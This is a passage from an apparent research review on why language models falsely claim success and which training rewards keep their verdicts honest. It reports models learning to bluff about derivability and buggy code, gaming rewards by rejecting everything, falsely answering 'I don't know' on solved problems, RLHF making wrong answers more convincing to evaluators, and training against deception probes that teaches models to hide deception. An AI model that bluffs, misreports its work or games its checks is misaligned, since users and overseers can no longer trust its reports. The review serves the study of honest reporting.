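No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, but honesty did not fully survive in all of them. Three code runs with ratios between 1.25 and 1.6 ended 39%, 49% and 58% honest. Many of the ratios in the table were also tested in only one run.

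The most direct test kept the payoffs fixed and changed the model. With r at 1.39 times b, sharpening raised the three-level model's ratio from 0.92 to 1.07. All three runs that started from the sharpened model survived, compared with none of the three that started from the original. A higher p probably explains much of this difference, but sharpening had also taught the model to handle derivable goals, which matters for a separate reason.

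### The fuller condition

The simple comparison looks only at buggy programs. A training set also contains correct programs, on which "correct" is the right answer and also earns b. Learning to say "correct" about them makes the model more likely to say it about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty includes this pull:

```
p̃r / b > 1 + κ,   where   κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)
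```

The terms depend on how much the model's verdict varies on each program. If h is the probability that the model answers "buggy", the program has a weight of h(1 − h). This weight is 0.25 when the two verdicts are equally likely and 0 when the model always gives the same one. In the second case, the program's group contains no contrast for the model to learn from.

- **p̃** is the success rate of attempts on buggy programs, averaged with these weights.
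- **W_t** and **W_o** are the total weights of the buggy and the correct programs.
- **c** is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on correct programs. In the code task, c equals b.
- **s** measures how far an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. It is 0 if the two kinds of program do not affect each other and 1 if the model treats them alike.

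For the Qwen coder before training, s was 0.89 and the correct programs had 1.04 times the weight of the buggy ones, which gives a κ of about 0.92. Its p̃ was 0.67, a little below its p of 0.735. Honesty should therefore rise from the first step only if the ordinary ratio pr/b is above about 2.1, rather than 1.

During training, p̃ tends to rise because a checker rewards valid certificates. As the model becomes certain about the correct programs, W_o shrinks and κ falls with it. Once κ is near zero, the condition is again the simple comparison, but with the model's current success rate instead of its initial one.

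The derivation treats the verdict as a single choice between two options and assumes that each training step is small. It also replaces the effect of each program on each other program with an average for that kind of pair, and assumes these averages are positive, as they were in every model measured. It leaves out how learning to write better certificates affects the verdict. The condition gives only the direction of one step, so predicting where a run ends requires knowing how the terms will change.

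### A real checker against a lottery

To isolate the effect of improving certificates, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery in some Datalog runs. On underivable goals, the lottery awarded r for the right verdict with a probability equal to the model's starting p, whether or not the certificate was valid. The checker and the lottery gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's average rose as the certificates improved.

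| Proof depth and starting pr/b | Final honesty with the checker | Final honesty with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, 0.80 | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Two levels, 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| Two levels, 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0–1% in four runs |
| Two levels, 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| Three levels, 0.92 | 20%, 47%, 36% | 0% in three runs |

Just below the threshold, bluffs become more common at first, while the remaining attempts earn rewards only when their certificates are valid. If the model improves quickly enough, attempts start to earn more than bluffs before the attempts disappear. In one run at 0.95, honesty was down to 6% at step 80 but finished at 68%. Every lottery run that started below the threshold collapsed.

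By the end of the four checked runs at 0.95, about 90% of the certificates in training were valid, compared with 78% for the starting model on the same puzzles. The improvement therefore did not come from attempting only easy puzzles.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) had already derived a related rule for unreliable checkers in *Rate or Fate?*. Under GRPO, a model should improve if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and get worse if the checker accepts wrong answers more often. They saw the predicted reversal when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially noisy rewards. The rule also explains why the models learned nothing about certificates from the lottery, which accepted valid and invalid ones equally often.

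Bottman and Oblomkov also built a simulation to estimate the chance of recovery. At 0.95, recovery was estimated to be near certain, and all four runs recovered. At 0.93, the estimate was 15% to 59%, depending on how the simulation handled the optimiser, and one of the two runs recovered. For the three-level model at 0.92, they recorded a forecast of 4% to 13% per run before the results were in, and none of the three runs recovered. This is a weak test, because the forecast implied a 66% to 88% chance of that outcome. The runs also fell further than the simulation predicted before they started to recover.

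### Dips above the threshold

Models trained just above the threshold often became less honest before becoming more honest, as the fuller condition predicts. On two-level Datalog, honesty at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose again to 94% or more.

The dip was far deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder recognised 66% of buggy programs before training, none at step 30, and 39% at step 100. Phi's rate fell from 65% to 7%, then recovered to 49% by step 200. A developer who stopped either run at step 30 would probably have concluded that the reward had failed.

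To test whether the correct programs caused the dip, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coder at the same ratio on buggy programs alone. It recognised 92% of held-out buggy programs by step 10 and all of them by step 20, but by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy. The correct programs had caused the dip, but had also kept the coder from giving the same verdict every time. The effect was very large, though this was a single run.

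### Paying too much for the honest verdict

If the payoff for finding bugs is high enough, the influence runs the other way, and learning to say "buggy" about buggy programs spreads to correct ones. The fuller analysis puts the limit at:

```
p̃r / b = 1 + (W_o × c) / (s′ × W_t × b)
```

Here s′ measures how far an update on a buggy program shifts the verdict on a correct one, compared with an update on another correct program. For both code models, the limit was a pr/b of about 2.15 to 2.2. That is barely above the roughly 2.1 needed for honesty to rise from the start, so almost no payoff could avoid both problems.

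| Ratio pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy (Qwen, Phi) | Correct programs called correct (Qwen, Phi) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66%, 65% | 80%, 74% |
| 0.95 | 0%, 3% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 74%, 66% | 79%, 78% |
| 3 | 93%, 87% | 45%, 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. At their lowest points earlier in these runs, Qwen called only 13% of correct programs correct and Phi only 30%. The honesty score doesn't reflect this damage because it counts only buggy programs. In self-verification terms, the reward had lowered the false acceptance rate and raised the false rejection rate.

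The test set contained equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so averaging the two columns gives overall accuracy. For Qwen, this was 73% before training, about 77% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. For Phi, it was about 70%, 72% and 70%. Even at a ratio of 2, which worked better, the models improved only slightly at telling buggy programs from correct ones. The rewards mostly changed which verdict the models preferred.

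Setting the reward too high did little harm on Datalog. A proved verdict of "derivable" received a reward of 1 there, which created a stronger incentive to keep giving the right verdict on derivable goals.

### Paying generously first

These results suggest a way to train at a payoff that would normally lead to collapse. The developer starts with a high r, so that the model keeps attempting certificates and gets better at them. Once the model's success rate times the target r/b exceeds 1, the developer lowers r to its target value.

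Bottman and Oblomkov trained the two-level Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate from 0.77 to 0.87. They then cut the payoff so that the ratio was 0.95 for the original model and 1.06 for the improved one. Over the next 100 steps, honesty stayed between 89% and 99%. Bluffs reappeared, reaching about 8% of answers on underivable training puzzles, then fell to under 2%. In models trained at the lower payoff from the start, honesty had fallen to between 6% and 48% before it recovered.

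The three-level model gained more. After sharpening and a cut to the payoff with an original ratio of 0.92, honesty stayed at or above 67% in all three runs and ended at 78% to 82%. Without sharpening, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%. The sharpened model had received 200 extra training steps, so the schedule also used more computation.

The result was less stable when the generous phase used a lottery. The two-level model's success rate stayed at 0.76, and after the cut its honesty dropped to 29% before ending at 83%. It recovered even though its ratio at the cut was only 0.93, so waiting for the ratio to pass 1 may not be necessary.

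These tests all used Datalog and started from just one model at each proof depth, trained with a generous reward. Nobody has yet tried the schedule on the code task, where too large a reward does the most harm and reducing it later would therefore be most useful.

### Paying only for certificates

The simplest remedy is to give unproved claims no reward, so that a bluff earns nothing and there is no threshold to worry about. In the sharpening runs, either Datalog verdict scored 1 with a valid certificate and 0 without one, and the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout.

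The same approach could in principle work for SAT, with a satisfying assignment or a proof trace as the certificate. But a model may be unable to write a valid proof trace for a large formula, and a group in which every attempt earns zero gives GRPO no training signal.

For code, a verdict of "correct" has no such certificate. If b were zero, only "buggy" could earn a reward, and the run without correct programs suggests that the model would soon call every program buggy. But if the developer knows the right verdict for each training example, the reward can use it. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a reward for logic problems that counts a claim of derivability as proved only if the checker has accepted a proof. A negative verdict without a proof gets no credit for being proved, but a separate part of the reward compares it with the known answer.

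Rewarding right verdicts without certificates can fail in another way, as *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) found when training a model to judge programs. In the training set, 85% of the programs deserved rejection, so a model could earn most of the reward by rejecting everything. As training went on, the reward rose, but accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one, so the model was also checking less. The full version of the reward gives most of the credit for a rejection only if the model supplies an input that breaks the program. (Programs that fail to compile are an exception.)

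### What remains after a collapse

A collapsed model might have lost the ability to recognise underivable goals, or it might have kept the ability but stopped using it in its answers. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the two-level Datalog model before reinforcement learning. Applied just before the model began to answer, the probe predicted whether the goal was derivable with 99% accuracy. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten collapsed models.

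The probe still ranked derivable goals above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The models therefore still contained information about which goals were derivable, even though they now answered "derivable" almost every time. For this reason, Bottman and Oblomkov call the collapse bluffing rather than forgetting.

However, the probe's scores for underivable goals had all shifted upwards. With its original cut-off, it labelled 55% to 98% of them derivable, so anyone using it as a lie detector without adjusting the cut-off would have missed most of the bluffs. On three-level Datalog, where the probe was about 90% accurate to begin with, its AUROC after collapse was 0.90 to 0.95. These results show only that the information was available to a probe, and they don't settle what probes reveal about a model's knowledge in general.

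### Is the honest verdict an admission of failure?

Honesty in these experiments means giving the right verdict on a goal or program, not admitting a failed attempt. The models had no way to say "I looked for a bug and could not find one." A model that called a buggy program buggy counted as honest even if its counterexample did not work. The Qwen coder trained at a ratio of 3 scored 93% for honesty, but 24% of the counterexamples it wrote for buggy programs were invalid. The honesty score does not record whether the model presented those counterexamples as valid.

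The difference is clearest in an experiment with school mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer cost a penalty. Adding the penalty to every payoff gives the same arithmetic as before, except that "I don't know" now has the guaranteed payoff. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was right 70% of the time, the threshold was a penalty of 2.34. At four times that penalty, the model collapsed into saying "I don't know" to at least 99% of held-out problems, falsely claiming ignorance even on all those it had solved in eight out of eight tries before training.

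Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of reward in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, but with the opposite aim of getting models to give up safely when success was unlikely. In one task, a small neural network could try to solve a maze for a reward of 1 or walk to an easily reached safe square for a smaller reward. When the smaller reward was 0.3 or more, the network soon went to the safe square every time. It could learn a useful mixture of the two when the safe reward was lower than its success rate in the maze, which is essentially the same comparison of rewards. A 4-billion-parameter language model playing Minesweeper also learned always to play safe when the reward for doing so was 0.5.

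Arora and colleagues traced the collapse to training updates that shrink once a model almost always chooses one option. Rewarding admissions of failure can therefore produce a model that admits failure on everything, which is no more informative than one that always claims success. Few models currently admit failure too often, though. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that leading models of the time almost never declined to answer, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties for mistakes.

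### Would the threshold hold in ordinary training?

The rule is a useful guide to which rewards are risky, but its exact value probably depends on the small models and simple payoffs in these experiments. Before reinforcement learning, the Datalog and code models were fine-tuned to begin each answer with the verdict, so it is reasonable to treat the verdict as a single choice. A reasoning model works on a problem at length first, and might learn to give a proof when it has found one and bluff when it has not. Its average success rate would then be a poor predictor of how it behaves on hard problems.

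A reward's error rate at the start of training can also be a poor guide to the results. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied checkers that wrongly accepted numerical answers close to the right one. Checkers that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer let fewer wrong answers through at the start than checkers that accepted errors on both sides, but they led to worse results. In such a case, the model can learn to produce the errors that the checker accepts.

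The payoffs were artificial too, because every bluff about a buggy program earned b. Real tests catch many bugs. If they missed one bug in ten and a bluff earned nothing on the rest, its average payoff would be 0.1b, and by the same arithmetic a much smaller r would be enough to keep the model honest. The r needed would rise if the model learned to recognise which bugs the tests miss.

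## Does training remove false claims or hide them?

Training can make false claims rarer without making a model more likely to report its failures. The model may fail less often, stop commenting on its invalid answers, or make mistakes that readers find harder to spot. To tell whether a model is hiding failures, researchers need to know whether it has any internal sign of them. Probes often find such signs, but they have not yet shown that a model has identified an answer as invalid when it calls that answer valid.

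### Three ways to get fewer false claims

In this invented example, a model attempts 200 puzzles before training and 200 afterwards:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid answers | 80 | 20 |
| Invalid answers claimed valid | 44 | 14 |
| False claims per attempt | 22% | 7% |
| False claim rate | 55% | 70% |

Someone who brings one puzzle to the model is now about a third as likely to receive a false claim. But when the model fails, it claims success more often than before. The failure rate and the false claim rate have moved in opposite directions:

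```
false claims per attempt = failure rate × false claim rate
before:  0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22
after:   0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07
```

Multiplying the change in each rate by the average of the other divides the drop of 15 percentage points between them. The lower failure rate accounts for a drop of 18.75 points (0.30 × 0.625), and the higher false claim rate for a rise of 3.75 points (0.15 × 0.25).

The rise from 55% to 70% might reflect a change in which puzzles the model fails, rather than in how it reports failures. Suppose 60 of the original failures were on easier puzzles, where the model claimed success half the time (30 claims), and 20 were on harder ones, where it claimed success 70% of the time (14 claims). If training taught the model to solve all the easier puzzles and changed nothing else, the false claim rate would rise from 55% (44 of 80) to 70% (14 of 20). The rise could also be due to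 chance, since the 95% interval for 14 out of 20 runs from 48% to 85%.

The false claim rate can also fall because a model's answers leave failures unmentioned. If two of the trained model's 20 invalid answers included a claim of success and the other 18 had no comment on validity, its false claim rate would be only 10%, but none of the answers would include an admission of failure. Feng and colleagues' anchored 7B models avoided this problem, since their invalid answers without comment fell along with their false claims.

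Finally, the errors can become harder to notice. Empty cells in a Sudoku grid are easy to see, but finding one repeated digit in a full grid takes work. If training replaces unfinished grids with full but invalid ones, the answers will mislead more readers even if the model's comments stay the same.

### Reading correctness from a model's activations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied six open-weight reasoning models, which often reach several answers before settling on one. They split the reasoning into sections at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare the answer in each section with the true one. They then trained a small network to use the model's activations at the end of a section to predict whether that section's answer was correct.

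For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the probes' AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on multiple-choice logic questions. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was above 0.9 on competition mathematics, but that test had only 25 problems. The Llama probes trained on school and general competition mathematics scored 0.56 and 0.63 on the logic questions, so they may not work on puzzles either. A probe for a version of Llama without reasoning training did much worse than the one for the reasoning model.

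The models did not make full use of this information. When the researchers cut off the Llama model's reasoning as soon as the probe's estimate passed 85%, it wrote 24% less and its accuracy barely changed (88.2% instead of 88.6%), which shows that the model kept reasoning after reaching right answers. Because the researchers tested the probe against the true answers, not against the model's own statements, the result does not show that the model called wrong answers right despite an internal sign of the error.

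In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Countdown puzzle, rewarding right answers and correct formatting. The trained model listed its attempts in a fixed style and ended each with a verdict. If the target was 28, the verdict was either "(this works)" or "(not 28)". Linear probes that read the activations just before "this" or "not" were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers.

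The researchers also tested whether these signals affected the verdict. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model report a solution it had not found, or reject one it had. They then switched off three of the model's 576 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text. This made the model reject nearly all the correct solutions in a set of 300. As a control, they repeated the test with random heads. The three heads attend to the target number in the prompt, which suggests that "this works" normally depends on a real comparison with that number.

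A 14-billion-parameter general reasoning model was harder to disrupt. After a similar edit, it often rejected a correct solution and then corrected itself, so other parts of the model probably contribute to the check.

These probes predict the verdict the model is about to give. If the model wrote "this works" after a wrong expression, a probe trained to distinguish "this" from "not" would probably predict "this". Finding a hidden error requires a probe that marks the expression as wrong when the model calls it right.

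### Wrong answers that models give with confidence

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in mathematics. They trained a probe on 100 problems and tested it on 200 others, where it distinguished Qwen2.5-3B's right solutions from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. For 65% of the wrong solutions, the model stated a confidence of at least 4 while the probe's estimated chance of an error was above 50%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it knows.

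However, the probe may mostly have detected how hard the problems were. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones still received higher error scores, but only 18 problems had solutions of both kinds. The wrong solutions also averaged 0.48, just below the cut-off for a detected error. For Qwen2.5-14B, right and wrong solutions scored almost the same (0.45 and 0.50). For a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, right solutions scored higher than wrong ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

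The probe was also poor at choosing among 12 solutions to the same problem. It picked a correct one 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for a majority vote. If it could separate right from wrong solutions to a single problem with an AUROC of 0.95, it should have done far better.

As further evidence of concealment, Yuan and colleagues report that a classifier trained on the text of the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.79 for a probe at the same point. But the classifier used only word frequencies, so it could not follow a calculation. A reader who redid the calculation might easily spot an error that the classifier missed.

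*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger text baseline. The researchers measured eleven features of each written solution, such as the frequency of sentences about checking or backtracking. A classifier given only these features predicted whether the answers of two Qwen3 models were right, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77. The hidden-state probe scored 0.81 for both models. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe needed a lead of at least 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and the probe's lead was smaller than that for both models.

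They also sampled new continuations from many points in each failed solution to find where it went wrong. In some failures, a single step turned a solution that could still succeed into one that almost never did. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave 81% of these solutions at least an even chance of being right, compared with 47% of the failures that could still have been rescued from every point tested. The activations might still have contained signs of these errors, because a differently trained probe reading the same activations scored the two kinds of failure in the opposite order.

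Yuan and colleagues' 18 problems are one source of evidence for some signal beyond difficulty, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) is another. It found that activations early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions once difficulty was taken into account, but still separated two answers to the same question. Models therefore probably do carry some information about their errors, but much less than an AUROC of 0.95 suggests.

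### Why a readable signal does not prove deception

Researchers who know which answers are right can train a probe to predict correctness from a model's activations, but the model itself may never make that prediction. For example, the activations of a model that has just written a Sudoku grid may still carry information about its digits. A powerful enough classifier could read those digits and check the grid, and would then score perfectly even if the model had checked nothing. Researchers often prefer linear probes because they can compute very little on their own, but even these can pick up indirect clues such as the length of a solution.

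A model can also carry information that it fails to use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer in 74% of cases where a model had given the wrong one, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

To show that a signal affects a claim, researchers must change the signal and see whether the claim changes, as Lee and colleagues did. Yuan and colleagues also altered activations, but to see whether answers would improve. In one experiment, subtracting the error signal raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. In another, limited to problems the models solved only some of the time, it raised a 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% but did not improve the 3B model's. Mixing the 3B model's activations equally with those from a correct solution cut its accuracy to zero. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal.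 The mixing result is weak support for this, because an edit that destroys the model's output reveals little about any one signal. The experiments also do not show whether the signal influences the model's stated confidence, which matters more for false claims.

Even if a signal controlled the model's claim that its answer is valid, that would not show that the model intended to deceive. Under the MASK benchmark's definition, a model lies only if it believes its answer is invalid and wants the reader to think it is valid. The three attention heads described by Lee and colleagues help explain how a model reaches a verdict, but they are not evidence that it wants to mislead anyone.

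*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reports that training a model against a probe that detects deception in its internals can teach the model to hide deception instead of being honest.

### Does human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards replies that people are likely to approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this training made wrong answers more convincing. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

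Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy hardly improved. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers calculated these rates only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which items it failed cannot explain the rise. They also tried a probing method that had detected planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

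*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that errors in the set-up could explain much of this result. The reward model had no access to the story, so it could not tell which answer was right. The model in training received only the beginning of the story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases, it could increase its reward only by making its arguments more persuasive.

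Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen slightly as the reward rose.

When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it cannot be the only reason for the original decline. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators face similar limits.

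The critique makes the evaluators' error rates poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, though it does not overturn them for those particular models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that RLHF can encourage misleading language. On its Marketplace benchmark, unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and misleading uses of true statements all became more common after RLHF. That study measured the language of the replies, not whether readers accepted more wrong answers.

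### How a checker's reward differs from approval

Suppose a model gives an invalid Sudoku grid and adds, "I have verified every row, column and box." The sentence does not affect a checker's reward, but a person who does not test the grid may rate the answer higher because of it. Training on that rating would make such sentences more common. Training on the checker's reward can also do so, but only as a side effect.

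Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself to test this difference. Accuracy rose, and how often evaluators accepted wrong answers increased much less than under the original rewards. The arguments about the stories were generally unconvincing because the reward depended only on the chosen answer. Evaluators often said they were unsure.

However, replacing people with a program is not enough. In the original programming experiment, the reward already came from a program that accepted any solution passing the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues designed it to imitate the human evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests. One of the trained model's solutions passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's solution to the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to see. A complete Sudoku checker avoids this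 problem because any grid that passes all its tests is valid.

### A test for removal or hiding

A study could distinguish the two by comparing a model before and after training on puzzles that both versions fail:

1. Before training, build a probe from the starting model's answers to a separate set of puzzles, with the checker's verdicts as labels. Include invalid answers that the model called valid. Fix the cut-off, and build a text-only classifier for comparison.
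2. Have both versions attempt the same new puzzles several times. Keep the puzzles that each version fails at least once, and give each puzzle equal weight.
3. Record what each version says about its invalid answers without being asked. Then ask separately for a yes-or-no verdict on each.
4. Apply the fixed probe to the same invalid answers.
5. Have each version judge the other's invalid answers too.

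The combination of results would point to different explanations:

| Unprompted reports after training | Forced verdicts | Fixed probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false claims, more admissions | Accepts fewer invalid answers | Detects errors as before | False claims have been removed |
| Fewer false claims, more silence | Accepts as many as before | Detects errors as before | The model has only stopped commenting |
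| Fewer false claims, more silence | Rejects most invalid answers | Detects errors as before | The model can recognise failures but does not volunteer them |
| As many false claims | Accepts as many as before | Detects errors as before | A sign of the error is present but does not reach the report |
| More false claims | Accepts more | Detects fewer errors | The errors are harder to notice, or the probe no longer works |

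The last case needs further tests. Training changes a model's activations, so a fixed probe can become less accurate even if the model still represents its errors. This happened to Bottman and Oblomkov's probe after their models learned to bluff. Training a new probe on the trained model would show whether the signal can still be read. But researchers should report the fixed probe's result first, because the new probe's result can depend on its design.

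Having the starting and trained models check each other's answers tests whether training has made errors harder to notice. If the starting model accepts more of the trained model's invalid answers than of its own, the trained model's errors are probably harder to spot. The evidence would be especially strong because models usually accept their own errors more readily than others' errors.

Such a study would need many puzzles. Detecting a drop in the false claim rate from 55% to 45% would require about 390 invalid answers, and a trained model that fails 10% of the time would have to make about 3,900 attempts to produce that many. Some of its failures would be on puzzles that the starting model can solve. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times. Countdown would be a practical first choice because its checker is simple and small open-weight models can already solve some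 of the puzzles.

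## Which methods make models' reports more accurate?

The most dependable method is to check each answer with a program and call it valid only if it passes. This prevents false claims about the rules the program tests, but not about any rule its programmer left out. Training can also improve a model's reports, but most studies of this measured how well models solve problems or judge answers, not how often they falsely claim success.

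| Method | What it rewards or checks | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to judge answers | Verdicts that match a checker's | Better verdicts; false claims not measured | Extra training |
| Training to confess | An accurate report, separate from the answer | Few unreported violations, but an unclear gain from training | An extra output, and a model to grade it |
| Training to abstain | "Unknown" when the clues don't settle the answer | Nearly perfect in some models, one-sided in others | Worked solutions or carefully chosen easy puzzles |
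| Checker feedback | Each attempt, with errors sent back to the model | More puzzles solved; false claims not measured | Repeated attempts |
| Withholding success statements | The final answer | No false claims about the rules tested | A complete and correct checker |

As described earlier, anchoring roughly halved the false claim rate in Feng and colleagues' 7B models, and rewarding only certificates kept Bottman and Oblomkov's models honest on logic problems.

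### Training a model to judge answers

A model that judges answers better should make fewer false claims, so one approach is to reward correct verdicts directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did this on mathematics problems with three Qwen2.5 models. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
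2. The researchers discard unusable answers, along with any problem that the model got wrong every time.
3. They select answers to many different problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model judges each answer and earns a reward if its verdict agrees with the program's.

With the even split, a model that called every answer correct would earn only half of the possible reward. The models got no reward for solving the problems themselves. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies in the usual way, with a reward only for right answers. They then had each version judge solutions written by a different model. The table shows how often the verdicts were right.

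| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge helped the smallest model most. For the 7B model, it beat ordinary training by only 0.7 percentage points. The scores combine both kinds of error, so they don't show whether the models accepted fewer wrong answers or rejected fewer right ones.

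Models tend to accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, so testing a model on its own answers is more relevant to false claims. In one test, the 1.5B model gave several answers to each problem and judged them, and the researchers combined its verdicts with a majority vote. Before training, the verdicts lowered accuracy on one of four problem sets by 3.6 points and barely changed it on the others. After the model was trained to judge answers, its verdicts did not lower accuracy on that set and raised it on the other three by 1.2 to 3.4 points. The largest gain came from solving one more problem out of 30.

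Training models to judge takes extra computation, but it shortened their solutions. After this training, the 7B model solved an average of 38.4% of problems across six sets, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training, and wrote about a quarter as much text. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised its accuracy to 40.3%.

Step 2 could make the method less effective on hard puzzles. The model never practises rejecting its answers to problems it always fails, even though it has the most opportunities to make false claims on those problems.

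A model can become much more accurate without gaining any way to admit failure. An earlier method, *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), taught models to alternate between solving and checking. In one version, each check scored +1 if its verdict was right and −1 if it was wrong. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH500 problems from 51.0% to 81.6%. But its format lets an attempt end only after a check that calls the answer correct, so when a model follows the format, every wrong final answer comes with a false claim of success.

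In *SATURN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on SAT formulas and gave the full reward only for a complete satisfying assignment. On formulas with five variables and 13 clauses, a 7B model's success rate rose from 53.9% to 89.5%. They also concluded that the training strengthened self-verification, but their evidence is a few sample solutions. Every formula was satisfiable, so the models never had to report that no solution existed.

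### Why accepting errors can pay

If training rewards only the final answer, a model's checks can get worse while its answers get better. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports this in very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained from scratch on 9×9 Sudoku and multiplication. The models used no ordinary language. On a Sudoku, the model filled in some empty cells, marked that step right or wrong, and tried again if it had marked it wrong.

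The researchers first taught the models to mark steps by fine-tuning them on a checker's verdicts. They then applied GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers, so a mark could affect the reward only by changing the answer. The table shows results before and after GRPO on the harder problems of the kind used in training, for models that gave each step a single mark.

| Model and task | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | Problems solved |
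|---|---|---|---|
| 4M, Sudoku | 41.3% → 70.0% | 1.9% → 1.4% | 46.3% → 53.8% |
| 16M, Sudoku | 50.5% → 75.8% | 4.3% → 4.3% | 53.1% → 58.0% |
| 4M, multiplication | 2.4% → 55.5% | 23.6% → 1.8% | 62.2% → 77.0% |
| 16M, multiplication | 1.4% → 9.3% | 13.9% → 1.1% | 76.7% → 81.1% |

After training, all four models solved more problems but also accepted more wrong steps. In multiplication they also rejected far fewer correct steps, so training mostly replaced wrong rejections with wrong acceptances.

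This exchange can pay because every rejection uses up an attempt. In a simplified version of the task, where a solution needs n right steps in a row, Yu and colleagues show that the average number of attempts needed to reach a right answer is:

```
attempts = n / ((1 − μ) × e₊ + μ × (1 − e₋))
```

Here μ is the share of proposed steps that are right, e₊ is the false acceptance rate and e₋ is the false rejection rate. The denominator is the share of proposed steps the model accepts.

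Suppose a problem needs ten steps and 80% of a model's proposed steps are right. A strict check accepts 10% of wrong steps and rejects 30% of right ones, while a lenient check accepts 50% of wrong steps and rejects 2% of right ones.

| | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed | 17.2 | 11.3 |
| Success with unlimited attempts | 70% | 30% |
| Success with at most 12 attempts | 5% | 25% |

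The strict check works much better if the model can keep trying, but the lenient check works better when attempts are limited, as they are in training.

This explanation fits multiplication better than Sudoku. The Sudoku models already rejected few correct steps, so they had little to gain from leniency, yet their false acceptance rates rose by more than 25 percentage points. Perhaps the reward did too little to keep their checks accurate.

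More detailed checks worked better on Sudoku. When the 4M model marked each part of a step separately, its false acceptance rate fell from 17.3% to 12.8% during GRPO, and the 16M model's rate hardly changed. In multiplication, however, the false acceptance rate rose even with detailed checks.

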